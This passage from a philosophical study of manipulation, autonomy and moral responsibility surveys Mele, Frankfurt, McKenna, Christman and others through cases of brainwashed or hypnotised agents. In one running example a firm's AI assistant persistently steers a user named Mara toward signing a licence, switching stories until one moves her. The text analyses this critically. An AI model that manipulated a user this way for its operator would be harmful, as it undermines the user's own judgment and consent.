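*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of response to the regress. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman rely on the structure of a person's attitudes, while Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Mele look at the procedure by which she came to have them. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), Dworkin holds that a person is autonomous only if she identifies with the influences that motivate her and her identification meets certain procedural constraints. According to Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), Dworkin calls the first condition authenticity and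 the second procedural independence. A person lacks procedural independence if an influence has made the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual".

The hypnotised Nora plainly fails this condition, but we can't tell that from her state of mind this morning. A Nora who came to love the viola over twenty years could have exactly the same thoughts and desires. We have to ask how she came to endorse practising, so Dworkin's second condition depends on her history, even if the relevant part happened only last night.

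McKenna nevertheless lists Dworkin among the philosophers who don't require a history, possibly because procedural independence concerns only the endorsement. Nora's father may have drilled the desire to practise into her, but on Dworkin's account it can become hers later, if nobody interferes when she decides what she thinks of it. It is also unclear which influences make an endorsement alien. A hypnotist's influence does, but a teacher who praises Nora at the right moment influences her too.

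### Frankfurt accepts the result

Frankfurt thought he didn't need a condition like Dworkin's. In 1975 Don Locke challenged him with the case of a devil, or a neurologist, who manipulates a person into meeting all of Frankfurt's conditions. Frankfurt answered that the causes of a person's identifications have no bearing on whether he acts freely and responsibly.

Frankfurt answered more bluntly when Fischer pressed the same point. In a 2002 reply, which McKenna quotes, he grants that a manipulator might give someone a completely new character, and says that this person would be responsible for what he then did. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and Frankfurt thinks it makes no difference whether they include somebody's plan: "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On his view, we may treat someone who is a pig like a pig, unless he is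 one against his will.

Frankfurt adds that a person's desires must fit reasonably well with the rest of his psychology to count as his own. This has the odd consequence that the more completely the hypnotist remakes Nora, the more the resulting desires count as hers. If he clumsily leaves her with a craving that she can't make sense of, she isn't responsible for acting on it, but she is if he is thorough enough to make the craving fit.

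### Suzie Instant

McKenna claims only that nobody has refuted Frankfurt, not that Frankfurt is right. He begins by setting aside an obvious way in which history matters. A man who chose to get drunk and drive is responsible for his crash, while a man who was force-fed two bottles of tequila and put behind the wheel is not, even if their states are identical when they crash. But the first man is responsible only because of an earlier free choice. The dispute is instead about whether a person needs a certain sort of past to perform an action that is free in its own right.

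To test this, McKenna imagines that a god creates a woman, Suzie Instant, as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a whole life. She has values that she can't simply drop, and she is proud of the years of effort she falsely remembers putting into forming them. She has to choose between working on an article all weekend and going to her beloved sister's wedding. She stays home and works, although she could have gone.

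The same god creates Suzie Normal as a zygote and leaves her to grow up. After thirty years she happens to be exactly like Suzie Instant, faces the same choice, and also stays at home. A compatibilist can hardly deny that Suzie Normal is responsible for missing the wedding. McKenna thinks it would be arbitrary to excuse Suzie Instant merely because she was formed in a moment instead of over thirty years.

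In one of Mele's stories, brainwashers replace the values of Beth, a philosopher, overnight with those of Ann, a more industrious colleague. Beth's state after the brainwashing could be exactly like Suzie Instant's. If that state is enough to make Suzie responsible, it seems enough to make Beth responsible too.

McKenna admits that most of us are inclined to excuse Beth, and suggests several explanations that Frankfurt could accept. Ann may be responsible for more than Beth is, since Ann is responsible both for working all weekend and for becoming the sort of person who does. We may also fear that if we hold Beth responsible, we will overlook how badly the brainwashers wronged her. And there can be good reasons not to blame someone who deserves it. If a woman falls into a coma while we are reproaching her, there is no point in continuing, even though she deserved the reproach. McKenna thinks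 this may be why it seems wrong to blame Beth if the brainwashers change her back as soon as she has acted. He also asks us to imagine vividly that Beth, still in her new state, has insulted our child or cheated us out of money, and thinks we may then find it natural to resent her.

Someone who thinks history matters can answer that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess her values, while nobody bypassed Suzie Instant's, because she has had her values since she began to exist. McKenna asks why bypassing matters. He imagines a woman who has absorbed the values of her obsessive professor parents without ever questioning them. Brainwashing her would take away her opportunity to shape her own values, even though it wouldn't destroy anything she had worked to build. Suzie Instant never had that opportunity either, so the best reason for excusing Beth seems to excuse her too.

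McKenna's argument makes it hard to keep both judgments, but doesn't settle which one to give up. The judgment about Suzie Instant may be weaker, since she is at least as strange as the people in Pereboom's early cases, and McKenna distrusts judgments about those. Beth had values of her own before the brainwashing and would have objected to the change, while the god who created Suzie Instant did not override anyone's objections. This difference could matter more to consent than to blame.

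McKenna says he finds a historical condition based on opportunity extremely appealing, but he worries that it would excuse too many people. It isn't clear how many of us ever had a real chance to assess our values, and those who did often couldn't have known how their choices would turn out. He has since proposed his own historical theory in *A Modest Historical Theory of Moral Responsibility*.

### Blaming a person with implanted values

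Talbert reaches Frankfurt's conclusion from a view of blame he shares with P. F. Strawson, that blame is a response to the good or ill will people show one another. If someone injures me to get what she wants, I need to know whether she thought her aim was worth my injury, but not how she came to think so.

Talbert agrees that some manipulated people are not to blame. In the thriller *The Manchurian Candidate*, scientists brainwash soldiers so that they act without using their own desires or values. We can't learn what the soldiers care about from what they do, so there is nothing for blame to respond to. If someone implanted a single overwhelming desire in a person who saw nothing good in acting on it, she would be like Quinn with his radios, and again might not be to blame. In both examples, the excuse is that the person's own judgments about reasons did not guide what she did. The same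 excuse would apply if an illness had put her in that state.

Beth has no such excuse, because she acts on her own judgment about what is worth doing. Talbert supposes that she deliberately injures Ann to delay Ann's research. If Ann isn't entitled to blame Beth, she has to treat the injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal, even though a calm and reflective colleague hurt her out of contempt. Talbert also asks how long the manipulation is supposed to excuse Beth. It is hard to believe that she could go ten years without deserving any praise or blame. But if she becomes responsible at some point, something must have changed besides her having had time to review her values, since the implanted values will influence that review.

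The argument about Ann's injury makes a strong case for blaming Beth, but it is difficult to extend to consent. Suppose Nora, in her new enthusiasm, lets the cellist sell her car to pay for the quartet's tour. She hasn't shown anyone ill will, and we wouldn't be ignoring anyone's injury if we said her permission didn't count. The cellist owed her a duty not to sell the car, and he wants to be free of it because of an attitude he paid to have installed in her. Talbert accepts that the dean wronged Beth by ordering her brainwashing, and he can separate that wrong from the question of whether she is to blame for hurting Ann. It is much less clear that we can separate the wrong done to Nora from the question of what her permission allows the cellist to do.

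### Values have to come from somewhere

Requiring a good history leads to a regress as well. In another of Mele's stories, a killer called Chuck once felt guilty about torturing animals and deliberately trained himself not to feel that guilt. Mele suggests that Chuck is responsible for what he does now partly because he helped to make himself this way. Talbert replies that only someone already drawn to cruelty would have chosen such a project. If Chuck has to be responsible for becoming cruel, it is hard to see why he doesn't also have to be responsible for having been drawn to cruelty, and so on back to some trait he didn't choose.

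Even without a hypnotist, Nora owes her love of the viola to her father, to a teacher she wanted to please, and perhaps to a recording she heard at fourteen. She didn't choose to be someone they would affect. Frankfurt is right that if values that came from outside could not be our own, none of our values would be.

Other people can also apply a test of present endorsement. If a concert organiser asks Nora to play for free, he can ask whether she is sure, and whether she is glad to be someone who says yes to such things, but he can't investigate her childhood. Renzo's point that people need a fair chance to find out what their duties are supports letting the organiser rely on her answers. Nora herself may not know much about where her values came from. Beth, in Mele's story, decides that she must have grown tired of her old life without noticing. But the cellist knows where Nora's enthusiasm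 came from, because he hired the hypnotist.

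## What history must a value have to be a person's own?

Defenders of a historical theory can deny that the enthusiasm the hypnotist gave Nora overnight is her own, and still accept that the same enthusiasm would have been hers if she had developed it over twenty years. But they have to say which histories prevent a value from being a person's own, without ruling out every value that came from outside.

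Alfred Mele has worked on this problem since the early 1990s, mostly through stories about pairs of people who are in much the same internal condition when they act. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) uses "internal condition" to cover every psychological truth about a person except those about how she came to be that way. If only one member of a pair acts freely, something other than their internal condition must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is their pasts.

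### Alike inside, with different pasts

Ann and Beth, the philosophers whom McKenna compares with Suzie Instant, come from Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*. Ann works at philosophy all day and loves it. Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things, and she has thought carefully about why over many years. The dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. After ordinary persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up longing to get to work, and she approves of the longing when she thinks it over. Mele thinks that Beth's new devotion to philosophy, unlike Ann's, is not her own.

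Some readers will feel that what happens to Beth is not very bad. Talbert discusses a harsher version from the same book, in which the manipulators turn her into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Mele's 2019 book *Manipulated Agents* has a fuller story of this kind, which Cyr quotes at length in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*. Sally was petty and somewhat cruel as a teenager, but she worked hard on her character and became one of the kindest people on earth. One night psychologists erase the values that made her kind and implant those of Chuck, the killer who trained himself out of his guilt. They leave her memory alone, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had only found unpleasant. She sees no good reason to refrain if she can get away with it, and she kills him that afternoon.

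Mele thinks Sally isn't responsible for the murder, and Cyr reports that most participants in some surveys about similar stories seem to agree. But we may be reluctant to blame Sally only because the psychologists undo everything that night and she will be her gentle self again by morning. McKenna suggested the same explanation for Beth's case.

A companion story, "One Good Day", avoids part of this worry. As Wenzel describes it in *Manipulated Agents*, Chuck receives Sally's good values and does something good. Mele thinks Chuck deserves no praise for it. Pity might explain why we excuse Sally, but not why we would deny Chuck credit.

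De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, retells a story that Mele first told in 2006 and returned to in 2019. Pat felt guilty about being a mediocre father and spent years turning himself into a wonderful one. Paul, also a mediocre father, was content to be selfish until scientists implanted much of Pat's hierarchy of values in him while he slept. Paul wakes up, remembers that his daughter wants to go to an expensive college, and wonders why he suddenly cares more about this than about the new car he wanted. He decides that he must have grown tired of his selfish ways. Later that day he takes out a large loan to pay for her first year.

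Neither father could have refused. Mele calls this a Luther-style inability, after Martin Luther's declaration that he could do no other. Someone with this inability reasons well and can't do otherwise because he sees so clearly what the situation calls for. De Marco thinks only Pat decides freely.

Paul's story also ends with a loan agreement. Even if his decision wasn't free, many people would expect him to repay the bank, which knew nothing about the scientists. So a convincing argument that Paul's new values aren't his own wouldn't settle whether the loan agreement binds him.

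### Mele's condition

Mele thinks the manipulators in these stories bypass their victims' capacities for control over their mental lives. De Marco lists the capacities to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values as examples. Far too many ordinary actions would be unfree under the simplest rule, which is that nobody acts freely on an attitude produced by bypassing unless she arranged or agreed to it. Under that rule, a dip in blood sugar that makes someone short-tempered might take away her freedom.

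De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, repeat an example of Mele's. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. Every day he feels a few urges to eat one. He can always resist them, but occasionally he doesn't. Then someone starts flashing subliminal messages at him that produce one extra urge a day, and he gives in to about one in twenty of those. Mele finds it implausible that Carl is responsible for the snacks he eats because of his own urges but not for those he eats because of the messages.

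The condition that Mele proposed in 1995 is accordingly narrower. Weimer quotes it in pieces. Put together, it implies that a person does not hold a value autonomously if all of the following are true:

1. She came to have the value in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, which may be fairly modest.
2. The bypassing has left her practically unable to shed the value.
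3. She did not carry out or arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has no attitudes, and never had any, that would support her identifying with the value, apart from attitudes that she also can't shed and that came from bypassing she didn't ask for.

A value that meets the condition isn't the person's own, but a value that doesn't meet it may still be foreign to her in some other way. The condition applies to one value at a time. Philosophers use "autonomous" to describe both a whole person and her relation to a single trait or motive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

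Without the bypassing requirement, the condition would apply to people who simply have deep convictions. Luther couldn't give up his beliefs when he faced the assembly at Worms, but it is reasonable to think that they were his own. A devoted father is in the same position. In one of Mele's examples, CIA agents convince such a father that they will make sure his children flourish if he uproots his devotion to them, and will destroy the children's lives if he doesn't. That would give him a decisive reason to shed the value. But he can't bring about this situation at will, and it is unlikely to arise, so in practice he can't stop loving his children.

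The inability to shed the value matters because a person who can drop a value at will, but keeps it, has some control over it, however it arrived. Cyr mentions Mele's imagined case of Mabel, who can immediately undo any mental change that manipulators make in her. Mabel is plausibly responsible for what she does, whatever anyone has done to her.

A person can also bypass her own judgement on purpose. If Nora had hired the hypnotist herself because she was tired of lying on the sofa, her new enthusiasm would have come about by the same process as in the original story, but it would have resulted from her own decision. A condition that ignored who arranged the bypassing would treat the two cases alike.

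The requirement about earlier attitudes, which Weimer puts in a footnote, matters in Nora's case. Before the cellist did anything, Nora already wanted to practise most evenings, and perhaps wished she were keener. If that wish supports identifying with her new enthusiasm, Mele's condition doesn't apply to her, even though the cellist acted without her knowledge. Beth had considered Ann's way of life and rejected it, so her earlier values give the new ones much less support. Implanted attitudes don't count as support because a thorough hypnotist would implant those too.

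### Stuck with a value she chose

In another of Mele's examples, Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience directly. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought, and judges it best to get rid of the desire at once, but she can't. Mele says that she developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously, so acquiring a desire autonomously isn't enough to keep it autonomous. Weimer points out that the 1995 condition doesn't yield this result, because nothing bypassed Alice's judgement when she took up the drug.

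Weimer adds a second addict, who has the willpower to quit if she ever decides to, but whose addiction stops her from thinking clearly about whether she should. She seems as stuck as Alice. So Weimer adapts a proposal by Richard Arneson. To go on holding a value autonomously, a person must be disposed to review it rationally when unexpected evidence calls for a review, and able to give it up if that is what she concludes. Suppose Luther had learned the night before he spoke that a rebellious translator had forged the passages he relied on. If he couldn't have taken this in, we might begin to doubt that he was in control of his convictions. (By one account he did leave room for it, saying that he would retract nothing unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him.)

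Weimer's requirement is useful for thinking about consent because a person's present abilities matter under it, but her present approval isn't decisive. We can ask what Nora would do if she began losing friends because of the long evenings, or if she learned about the hypnotist.

### Would she object if she knew?

In 1991, John Christman held that a desire is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and that approval didn't depend on irrationality or a lack of self-awareness. Mele objected to this version of the theory with the case of Alice, who approved of how her addiction began.

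Christman later replaced it with a test of how she would respond to the value now. The value is autonomous only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length, knowing how it came about. The test takes her history into account without requiring a list of bad histories. A man who learns that his mother taught him to love opera so that he would keep her company may feel a little used but go on loving it, and on Christman's view that love can still be his own.

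Weimer objects that the manipulators have already changed the person who does the reflecting. If Beth learns what the dean did, she may well conclude that he did her a favour, because she now thinks that philosophy matters more than almost anything. Ann, reflecting on her own past, wouldn't feel alienated either. The test can then fail to distinguish Ann from Beth, although the difference in their histories was the reason for wanting a historical theory. Christman could reply that few people would be untroubled by such news, but a careful brainwasher would have prepared Beth for it.

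Beth's reaction also depends a good deal on how someone describes the history to her. She might react calmly to "your priorities shifted after the dean took an interest in your career" and furiously to an account of the brainwashers. Christman asks for an adequate description, and in a case of secret brainwashing the first description obviously leaves out too much. Whether a description is adequate is less obvious when every influence was a conversation and people disagree about what the conversations were for.

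### A bad past, or no past at all

Mele's conditions are negative: they describe a history that a person must *not* have. His 2019 version is about actions. Cyr notes that it drops the idea of values a person can't shed. On this version, someone does not act freely, and is not responsible for what she does, if:

1. For years, until the manipulators reached her, her values ruled out even a desire to do that sort of thing.
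2. She was responsible for having values like that.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically transformed her values, so that the act now attracts her.
4. Because of this, she has at least a Luther-style inability to do otherwise. Or she can do otherwise, but the only values that contribute to this ability are also products of the manipulation and radically unlike the ones she lost.

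All of this is true of Sally. It gives weight to the character she had worked to build, which the psychologists took from her, as well as to what they put in its place.

Under a positive historical condition, an agent can act responsibly only if she has the right kind of past. Mele thinks every such condition implies that nobody could be responsible for her first action. He tests this implication on instant agents, who come into existence fully formed. His own example is Athena, who appears by magic with a complete set of beliefs and values and can shed any of them immediately. If Athena is possible, she seems able to act responsibly in her first moment. Donald Davidson would have said that a creature with no past has no thoughts, so Mele also imagines "minutelings". Technicians grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one a copy of a real person's psychology,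 including false memories. Each minuteling lives for at most a minute, long enough to make one important decision.

Mele is agnostic about whether the minuteling is responsible for its decision, and he isn't certain that Athena is possible. He argues only that such cases are a reason to stop at a negative condition, since a positive one goes further than the stories about Beth and Sally support. A negative condition also lets him excuse Beth without excusing Suzie Instant, two judgments that McKenna found hard to reconcile.

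John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a much more demanding positive condition. They think that a person is responsible for an action only if the "mechanism", or process, that leads to it is her own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, she must have come to see herself, on the basis of evidence, as an agent whose choices make a difference in the world and as someone whom others may fairly resent or thank for what she does.

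An ordinary child could meet these conditions gradually. She knocks over her brother's tower, he cries, and her mother is cross. After enough such episodes, she has good evidence that she acts and that people blame her for what she does. Sally had taken responsibility for the way she used to make decisions, but on Fischer's view, if the psychologists changed her enough, she killed George through a new kind of process for which she had never taken responsibility.

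Mele tests the demand for evidence with a story about Phil, a philosopher who believes that nobody deserves praise or blame. Phil is kind and spends many Saturdays building houses for a charity. One night surgeons implant the belief that he does deserve credit for his good deeds. He goes off to build houses as usual, but this time he feels rather pleased with himself. His new belief came from surgery, not evidence, yet few readers would conclude that he isn't responsible for that morning's work.

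The example makes the evidence requirement look too strict. It is a weaker objection to the idea of ownership as a whole, because the generosity that took Phil to the building site was there long before the surgeons changed his opinion of it.

### Where children start

Small children are a more pressing test than minutelings because they are real. A father who teaches his two-year-old to share, or to grab, doesn't bypass her capacity to assess values, because she barely has one yet. A condition against bypassing therefore barely applies to early upbringing, good or bad. This is awkward for the condition, because many people think that strict early training, like Plum's in Pereboom's Case 3, could affect what someone deserves.

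A strong positive condition has the opposite problem. If a child could be responsible only for acting on values she was already responsible for having, she could never start being responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's account avoids this problem because it allows a child to learn from actions for which she isn't yet responsible. Mele considers a minimal condition that also avoids it, which requires that a person has acted at least once before and doesn't have a history like Sally's. But he thinks requiring an earlier action adds very little, and it would hardly help anyone decide between sharing and grabbing.

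Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers assess childhood influences by their later effects. In a passage from their 2008 book on education, quoted in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (Pérez de Calleja 2019), they say that the sources of a person's actions are authentic or inauthentic only relative to later behaviour, depending on whether the person will be responsible for the behaviour that comes from them. On this view, a parent who trains a toddler to wait before she hits back may be giving her an authentic habit, although the toddler never agreed to it, because the habit helps her become someone who is responsible for what she does. Training that left her unable to consider whether hitting was wrong would be inauthentic.

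Haji and Cuypers's view gives parents sensible guidance and explains how values that a child didn't choose can still be her own. It is harder to apply to adults. To decide whether Beth's new devotion is authentic, we would have to decide whether she is responsible for acting on it, which is a large part of what we were trying to find out. Someone who suspects that a person can be to blame for acting on values that aren't her own will also object to tying authenticity to responsibility.

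Haji had earlier discussed children who are conditioned into a new habit of deliberating by techniques that bypass their control over their own minds. He thinks such a child can still be autonomous, as long as the child can become aware of the habit, reflect on it critically and counteract it. Pérez de Calleja doesn't share Haji's intuitions about the example.

### Overnight or over a year

Beth, Sally and Paul all change in a single night, and Mele's 2019 condition requires the change to be sudden and very recent. If a team spent a year turning Sally into a killer, her case would not meet the condition, but she might still not be responsible. As De Marco explains, Mele offers the condition to account for cases like Paul's and doesn't claim that it covers every manipulated person.

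Other philosophers who appeal to bypassing also require a significant change, though they differ over what makes it significant. De Marco suggests that it might depend on how many attitudes change and by how much, how central they are to the person, or how hard they are to resist or revise. De Marco doesn't list how long the change takes. Suppose the person flashing messages at Carl used the same method to shift his values slightly each day, with each shift as trivial as one extra urge to eat a snack. After some years Carl might be as different from his old self as Sally was on her terrible morning. No single day would bring a significant change, so a defender of these theories would do better to compare Carl's values at the start with his values at the end.

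A person whose values change slowly, over a year, has many opportunities to assess them, which Sally lacked. McKenna's historical condition requires an opportunity to assess a value critically, using abilities of one's own, and Fischer requires a "reasonable and fair opportunity" to pass it through one's character and practical reasoning. But Paul had enough time in a few hours to think about his new love for his daughter, and his decision still wasn't free, because the values he used to assess that love were also new. De Marco contrasts him with Judith, whose manipulators implant only a strong desire to punch her friend Jane. If Judith has time to think, she can judge this desire by everything else she cares about.

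Someone who changes slowly may begin in Judith's position and end in Paul's. In the first month she assesses a small change by her old values, but by the tenth she assesses another by values that mostly came from the earlier changes. De Marco says that no defender of a bypassing theory has yet fully explained how a person like Paul comes to act freely on his implanted values, which bears on whether people can eventually make such values their own.

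### When she reasons her way there

The manipulators in the earlier examples all worked on people who were asleep or unaware of what they were being shown. Pérez de Calleja discusses indoctrination that makes people think. Her main examples are young people recruited by the Islamic State group (ISIS), and she draws on Dounia Bouzar's work on radicalisation and how to reverse it. These recruits reasoned a great deal before accepting the group's doctrines, and endorsed them on reflection. Pérez de Calleja argues that they didn't adopt even the first of their new views autonomously, and that none of the main theories of autonomy can explain why.

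Her explanation is that the recruits' emotional needs came to limit the conclusions their reasoning could reach. To see how this might work, suppose that a recruiter befriends a lonely eighteen-year-old student. He answers her questions, gives her things to read and encourages her to argue back. Her ability to reason is intact, and she uses it at every step, accepting each doctrine because the case for it seems good to her. But by then the group is her only company, and she can no longer seriously consider a thought that would mean losing it.

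Pérez de Calleja proposes that autonomous reasoning requires an emotional condition, which covers a person's emotional state and the people they depend on emotionally. Her sketch of this condition is tentative, and it is hard to say how much emotional dependence it should allow. Some has to be acceptable, because most people would find it painful to reach a conclusion that cost them their friends, and she doesn't think that autonomous people have to be emotionally independent of others or detached from their own beliefs. She also leaves open whether the recruits are to blame for what they later did.

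One could read Mele's condition broadly enough to cover the student, but bypassing would then no longer be enough to distinguish the recruiter from some ordinary teachers. Weimer reports that the capacities in question include the ability to identify with values on the basis of *informed*, critical reflection. The student didn't know that the friendship was a technique, and one could say that the recruiter bypassed this ability by keeping that from her. But a teacher who praises a timid pupil to interest her in chemistry may not disclose her purpose either. If concealing a purpose is enough for bypassing, we would need some other way to tell the recruiter from the teacher.

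On the narrow reading, a person's capacities are bypassed only when they aren't used at all. This makes the condition clear, but it means that the recruiter doesn't count as bypassing anyone's capacities. De Marco accepts a similar result in a more benign case. He imagines a new teaching technique that reforms serious offenders by fully engaging their capacities for control over their mental lives. It might change them as much as a drug given without their consent, but a bypassing theory wouldn't imply that they act unfreely afterwards. This seems right if a prison school uses the technique because it wants its pupils to do well. But the theory also wouldn't imply that customers act unfreely after a company uses the technique on them.

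The dean in Mele's story turned to brainwashers only because ordinary persuasion had failed. Suppose he had instead been able to give Beth an endlessly patient companion with excellent timing. Over a year, it tells her true things about the pleasures of hard work and the books she might write, usually on evenings when her other interests have disappointed her. She considers what it says, argues with some of it, and by the following spring works the same hours as Ann. Mele's 2019 condition doesn't apply to her because the change was gradual. His 1995 condition doesn't apply either, if bypassing is read narrowly. Both are only sufficient conditions, so Beth's new values might still fail to be her own, but anyone who thinks they aren't hers will have to find the fault in how the companion used her reasoning.

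## Does it matter whether someone intended the influence?

Beth's patient companion worked for the dean, who wanted her to change. Suppose instead that Beth had spent the year living next door to a retired scholar who liked to talk. By coincidence, he told her the same true things about hard work, mostly on evenings when her other interests had disappointed her. She would end the year with the same values, reached through the same conversations. If those values are less her own when the dean arranged the conversations, it must be because he intended to change her.

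### When nobody planned it

Pereboom thinks that whether anyone intended the influence makes no difference to what the influenced person deserves. He and Mele have both discussed versions of the manipulation cases in which a machine or a force field that arose by chance replaces the manipulator. Pereboom would still excuse Plum, because Plum has no more control over a force field than over a team of neuroscientists.

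In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom lists several writers who disagree, including William Lycan and Adam Feltz. They think a person deserves blame only if nobody intentionally manipulated her or determined what she would do. On this view, Plum can be to blame in an ordinary deterministic world even though he isn't when neuroscientists control him. Fischer, by contrast, thinks someone can be responsible even if another agent planned everything that person would do, as long as the planner acted only at the beginning of the person's life, as God does in Leibniz's theology. Fischer excuses Plum in Case 1 because the neuroscientists intervene directly, so the process that leads to the murder isn't Plum's own.

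The idea that a plan matters in itself is a little odd. It would mean that two men could live identical lives but only one would deserve blame, because of what a goddess intended before they were born. Neither man could ever find out whether his life had been planned.

But a plan can matter in other ways. A common defence of "nudges", which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, is that people are always under some influence of this kind, so there is nothing wrong with choosing it deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives a counterexample. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Jones wrongs his rival, whereas an accidental bump would have made the rival late for his interview without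 wronging him.

Intention may therefore affect whether someone wronged Mara, even if it doesn't affect how free she was. This matters to consent because the firm that planned the influence is also relying on her permission. If a force field had given Nora her enthusiasm for the viola, the cellist could ask Nora for permission to sell her car in much the same good faith as a concert organiser who takes her word.

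### The source of an action

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias tried to show that a manipulator's plan also affects the freedom of the person manipulated. Tierney and Glick explain and criticise this theory in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*.

The theory starts from interventionism, roughly the view that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Turning a tap causes water to flow because setting the tap differently would change the flow.

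Deery and Nahmias apply this to a version of Mele's zygote story. Danny, who lives in a deterministic world, was conceived in the usual way. Thirty years later he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID, thinks it over and keeps the money. Manny's life is exactly the same, except that the goddess Diana put his zygote together so that he would keep the money. Each man's decision causes the theft, since he would have returned the wallet if he had decided to. But Deery and Nahmias think that only Danny's decision is the *source* of the theft, and that people are responsible only for actions they are the source of.

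They define the source of an event as the factor with the strongest causal link to it. A factor's link is stronger than a rival's if it does better in two respects:

1. With the circumstances held fixed, it predicts what happens under a wider range of changes to the factor itself. Tierney and Glick call this reliability.
2. It predicts what happens across a wider range of changes in the circumstances. Tierney and Glick call this stability.

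Danny's and Manny's decisions are both fairly stable. Each would lead to the theft in rain or snow, and whether the wallet was black or brown, but not if a police officer suddenly appeared. Diana's decision is more stable, because she would have foreseen the officer and made a slightly different zygote so that Manny still stole the wallet. She is therefore the source of Manny's theft, and Danny has no equivalent of Diana.

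Marius Usher, who has a similar theory, objects that Diana did her work thirty years earlier and can't do anything about the weather on the day. Tierney and Glick think this misunderstands the test, which is to imagine a world where it rains that day. In that world, Diana would have planned for rain from the start.

We can apply the theory to Mara with invented numbers. Her six months might go in 100 different ways. For example, a relative might fall ill, or she might change jobs or read that a hospital has leaked its patients' files. With the assistant, she signs the licence in 95 of these variations, because it tries another kind of story whenever one fails to move her. With only friends, newspapers and luck to influence her, she signs in 20. If the assistant did nothing further to keep her to the decision she has reached just before signing, that decision would lead to a signature in 60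 of the 100 variations, since an alarming headline or a worried sister would sometimes change her mind.

If ordinary life had led Mara to sign, her own decision would have a more stable link to the signature, at 60, than anything outside her, at 20 or less. With the assistant, her decision still scores 60, but the firm's decision to train the assistant scores 95. If the firm's decision is also at least as reliable as hers, the firm is the source of the signature.

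A force field that arises by chance doesn't adjust to obstacles as Diana or the assistant would, so on this theory it is unlikely to be the source of anyone's theft. Deery and Nahmias accept that a person influenced by such a field might be responsible for what he does. Tierney and Glick doubt that the theory does better than other soft-line replies, because defenders of manipulation arguments readily replace the manipulator with a machine or a force field.

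Deery and Nahmias later argued, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, that manipulation arguments wrongly assume that determinism implies perfect prediction is possible. If they are right, a planner like Diana may be impossible even in a deterministic world. Mara's assistant doesn't need Diana's foresight, because it talks to Mara every day and can correct its mistakes.

### The hit man and the pothole

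Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can conflict. They imagine a mafia boss who hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday, and does. Her decision has the more reliable link to the murder, because she could have chosen many different methods and times, while the boss could choose only whether to hire someone and whom. But the boss's decision has the more stable link. The assassin has taken a job, so rain, a cold or a favourite film on television wouldn't put her off as they might someone who kills for fun, and if she failed, the boss could hire somebody else.

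Deery and Nahmias don't say how to weigh one kind of strength against the other. If a source has to be strongest in both, neither the boss nor the assassin is the source of the murder, so neither is responsible for it, which is absurd. If being strongest in either is enough, both are sources. But then Manny is a source too, because his decision is as reliable as Diana's, and the theory no longer distinguishes him from Danny.

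Tierney and Glick argue against giving stability priority, using the example of a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might have the more stable link to the crash, but that wouldn't excuse the driver. He would still have no excuse if a careful truck driver was also involved and her truck's momentum made a crash likely in a wider range of conditions, because she did nothing wrong, however stable her contribution was.

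Another response is that people can be sources of their actions to different degrees. Manny and Danny would then be sources to the same degree, because their decisions have equally strong links to their thefts. Diana's role could make Manny less of a source only if their shares had to add up to a fixed total. Tierney and Glick see little reason to think they must, since several people can each be fully responsible for something they do together.

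These objections make it hard to use facts about stability to work out who deserves blame, but Tierney and Glick still think such facts are useful for deciding where to intervene. The best way to prevent the crash might have been to fill in the pothole, whoever was to blame. Similarly, whether or not Mara is responsible for her decision, changing what the firm trains its assistant to do would probably prevent more signatures than giving her a warning, which the assistant could persuade her to ignore.

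### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested whether people blame someone less for an act that another person planned. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, gave 78 American adults a story about a food shortage in a small country. In one version, the government destroys farm machinery and burns food stores so that hungry industrial workers will attack a neighbouring country. In the other, it causes the same damage by accident. In both, the workers, who know nothing of the government's aims, hear that a village has food, raid it and kill innocent people. Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 5.32 after the accident and 4.35 after the plot.

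Another study, with 334 participants, kept the same plot and varied only whether it succeeded. The workers attacked either the village the government intended or a different one. Participants blamed the workers slightly less when they attacked the intended village (3.89 against 4.27), but blamed the government about equally in both versions. In a later study of 405 people, using four different stories, participants' belief that the planner *made* the others act helped to explain why they blamed those others less, but their belief that the planner had acted wrongly did not.

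In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tried to find out which part of manipulation affects these judgments. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants and six stories. In one story, Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro, next to a businessman. A tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into the businessman's coffee, knowing that the drug will make him want to kill. The businessman jumps up and deliberately knocks the table into Cedric, who hits his head and dies. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman knocks the table into Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded.

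Participants rated responsibility on a seven-point scale. Across the six stories, when characters in the businessman's position meant to kill, their ratings were 2.21 points lower after full manipulation than after an accident like the one involving the pigeon.

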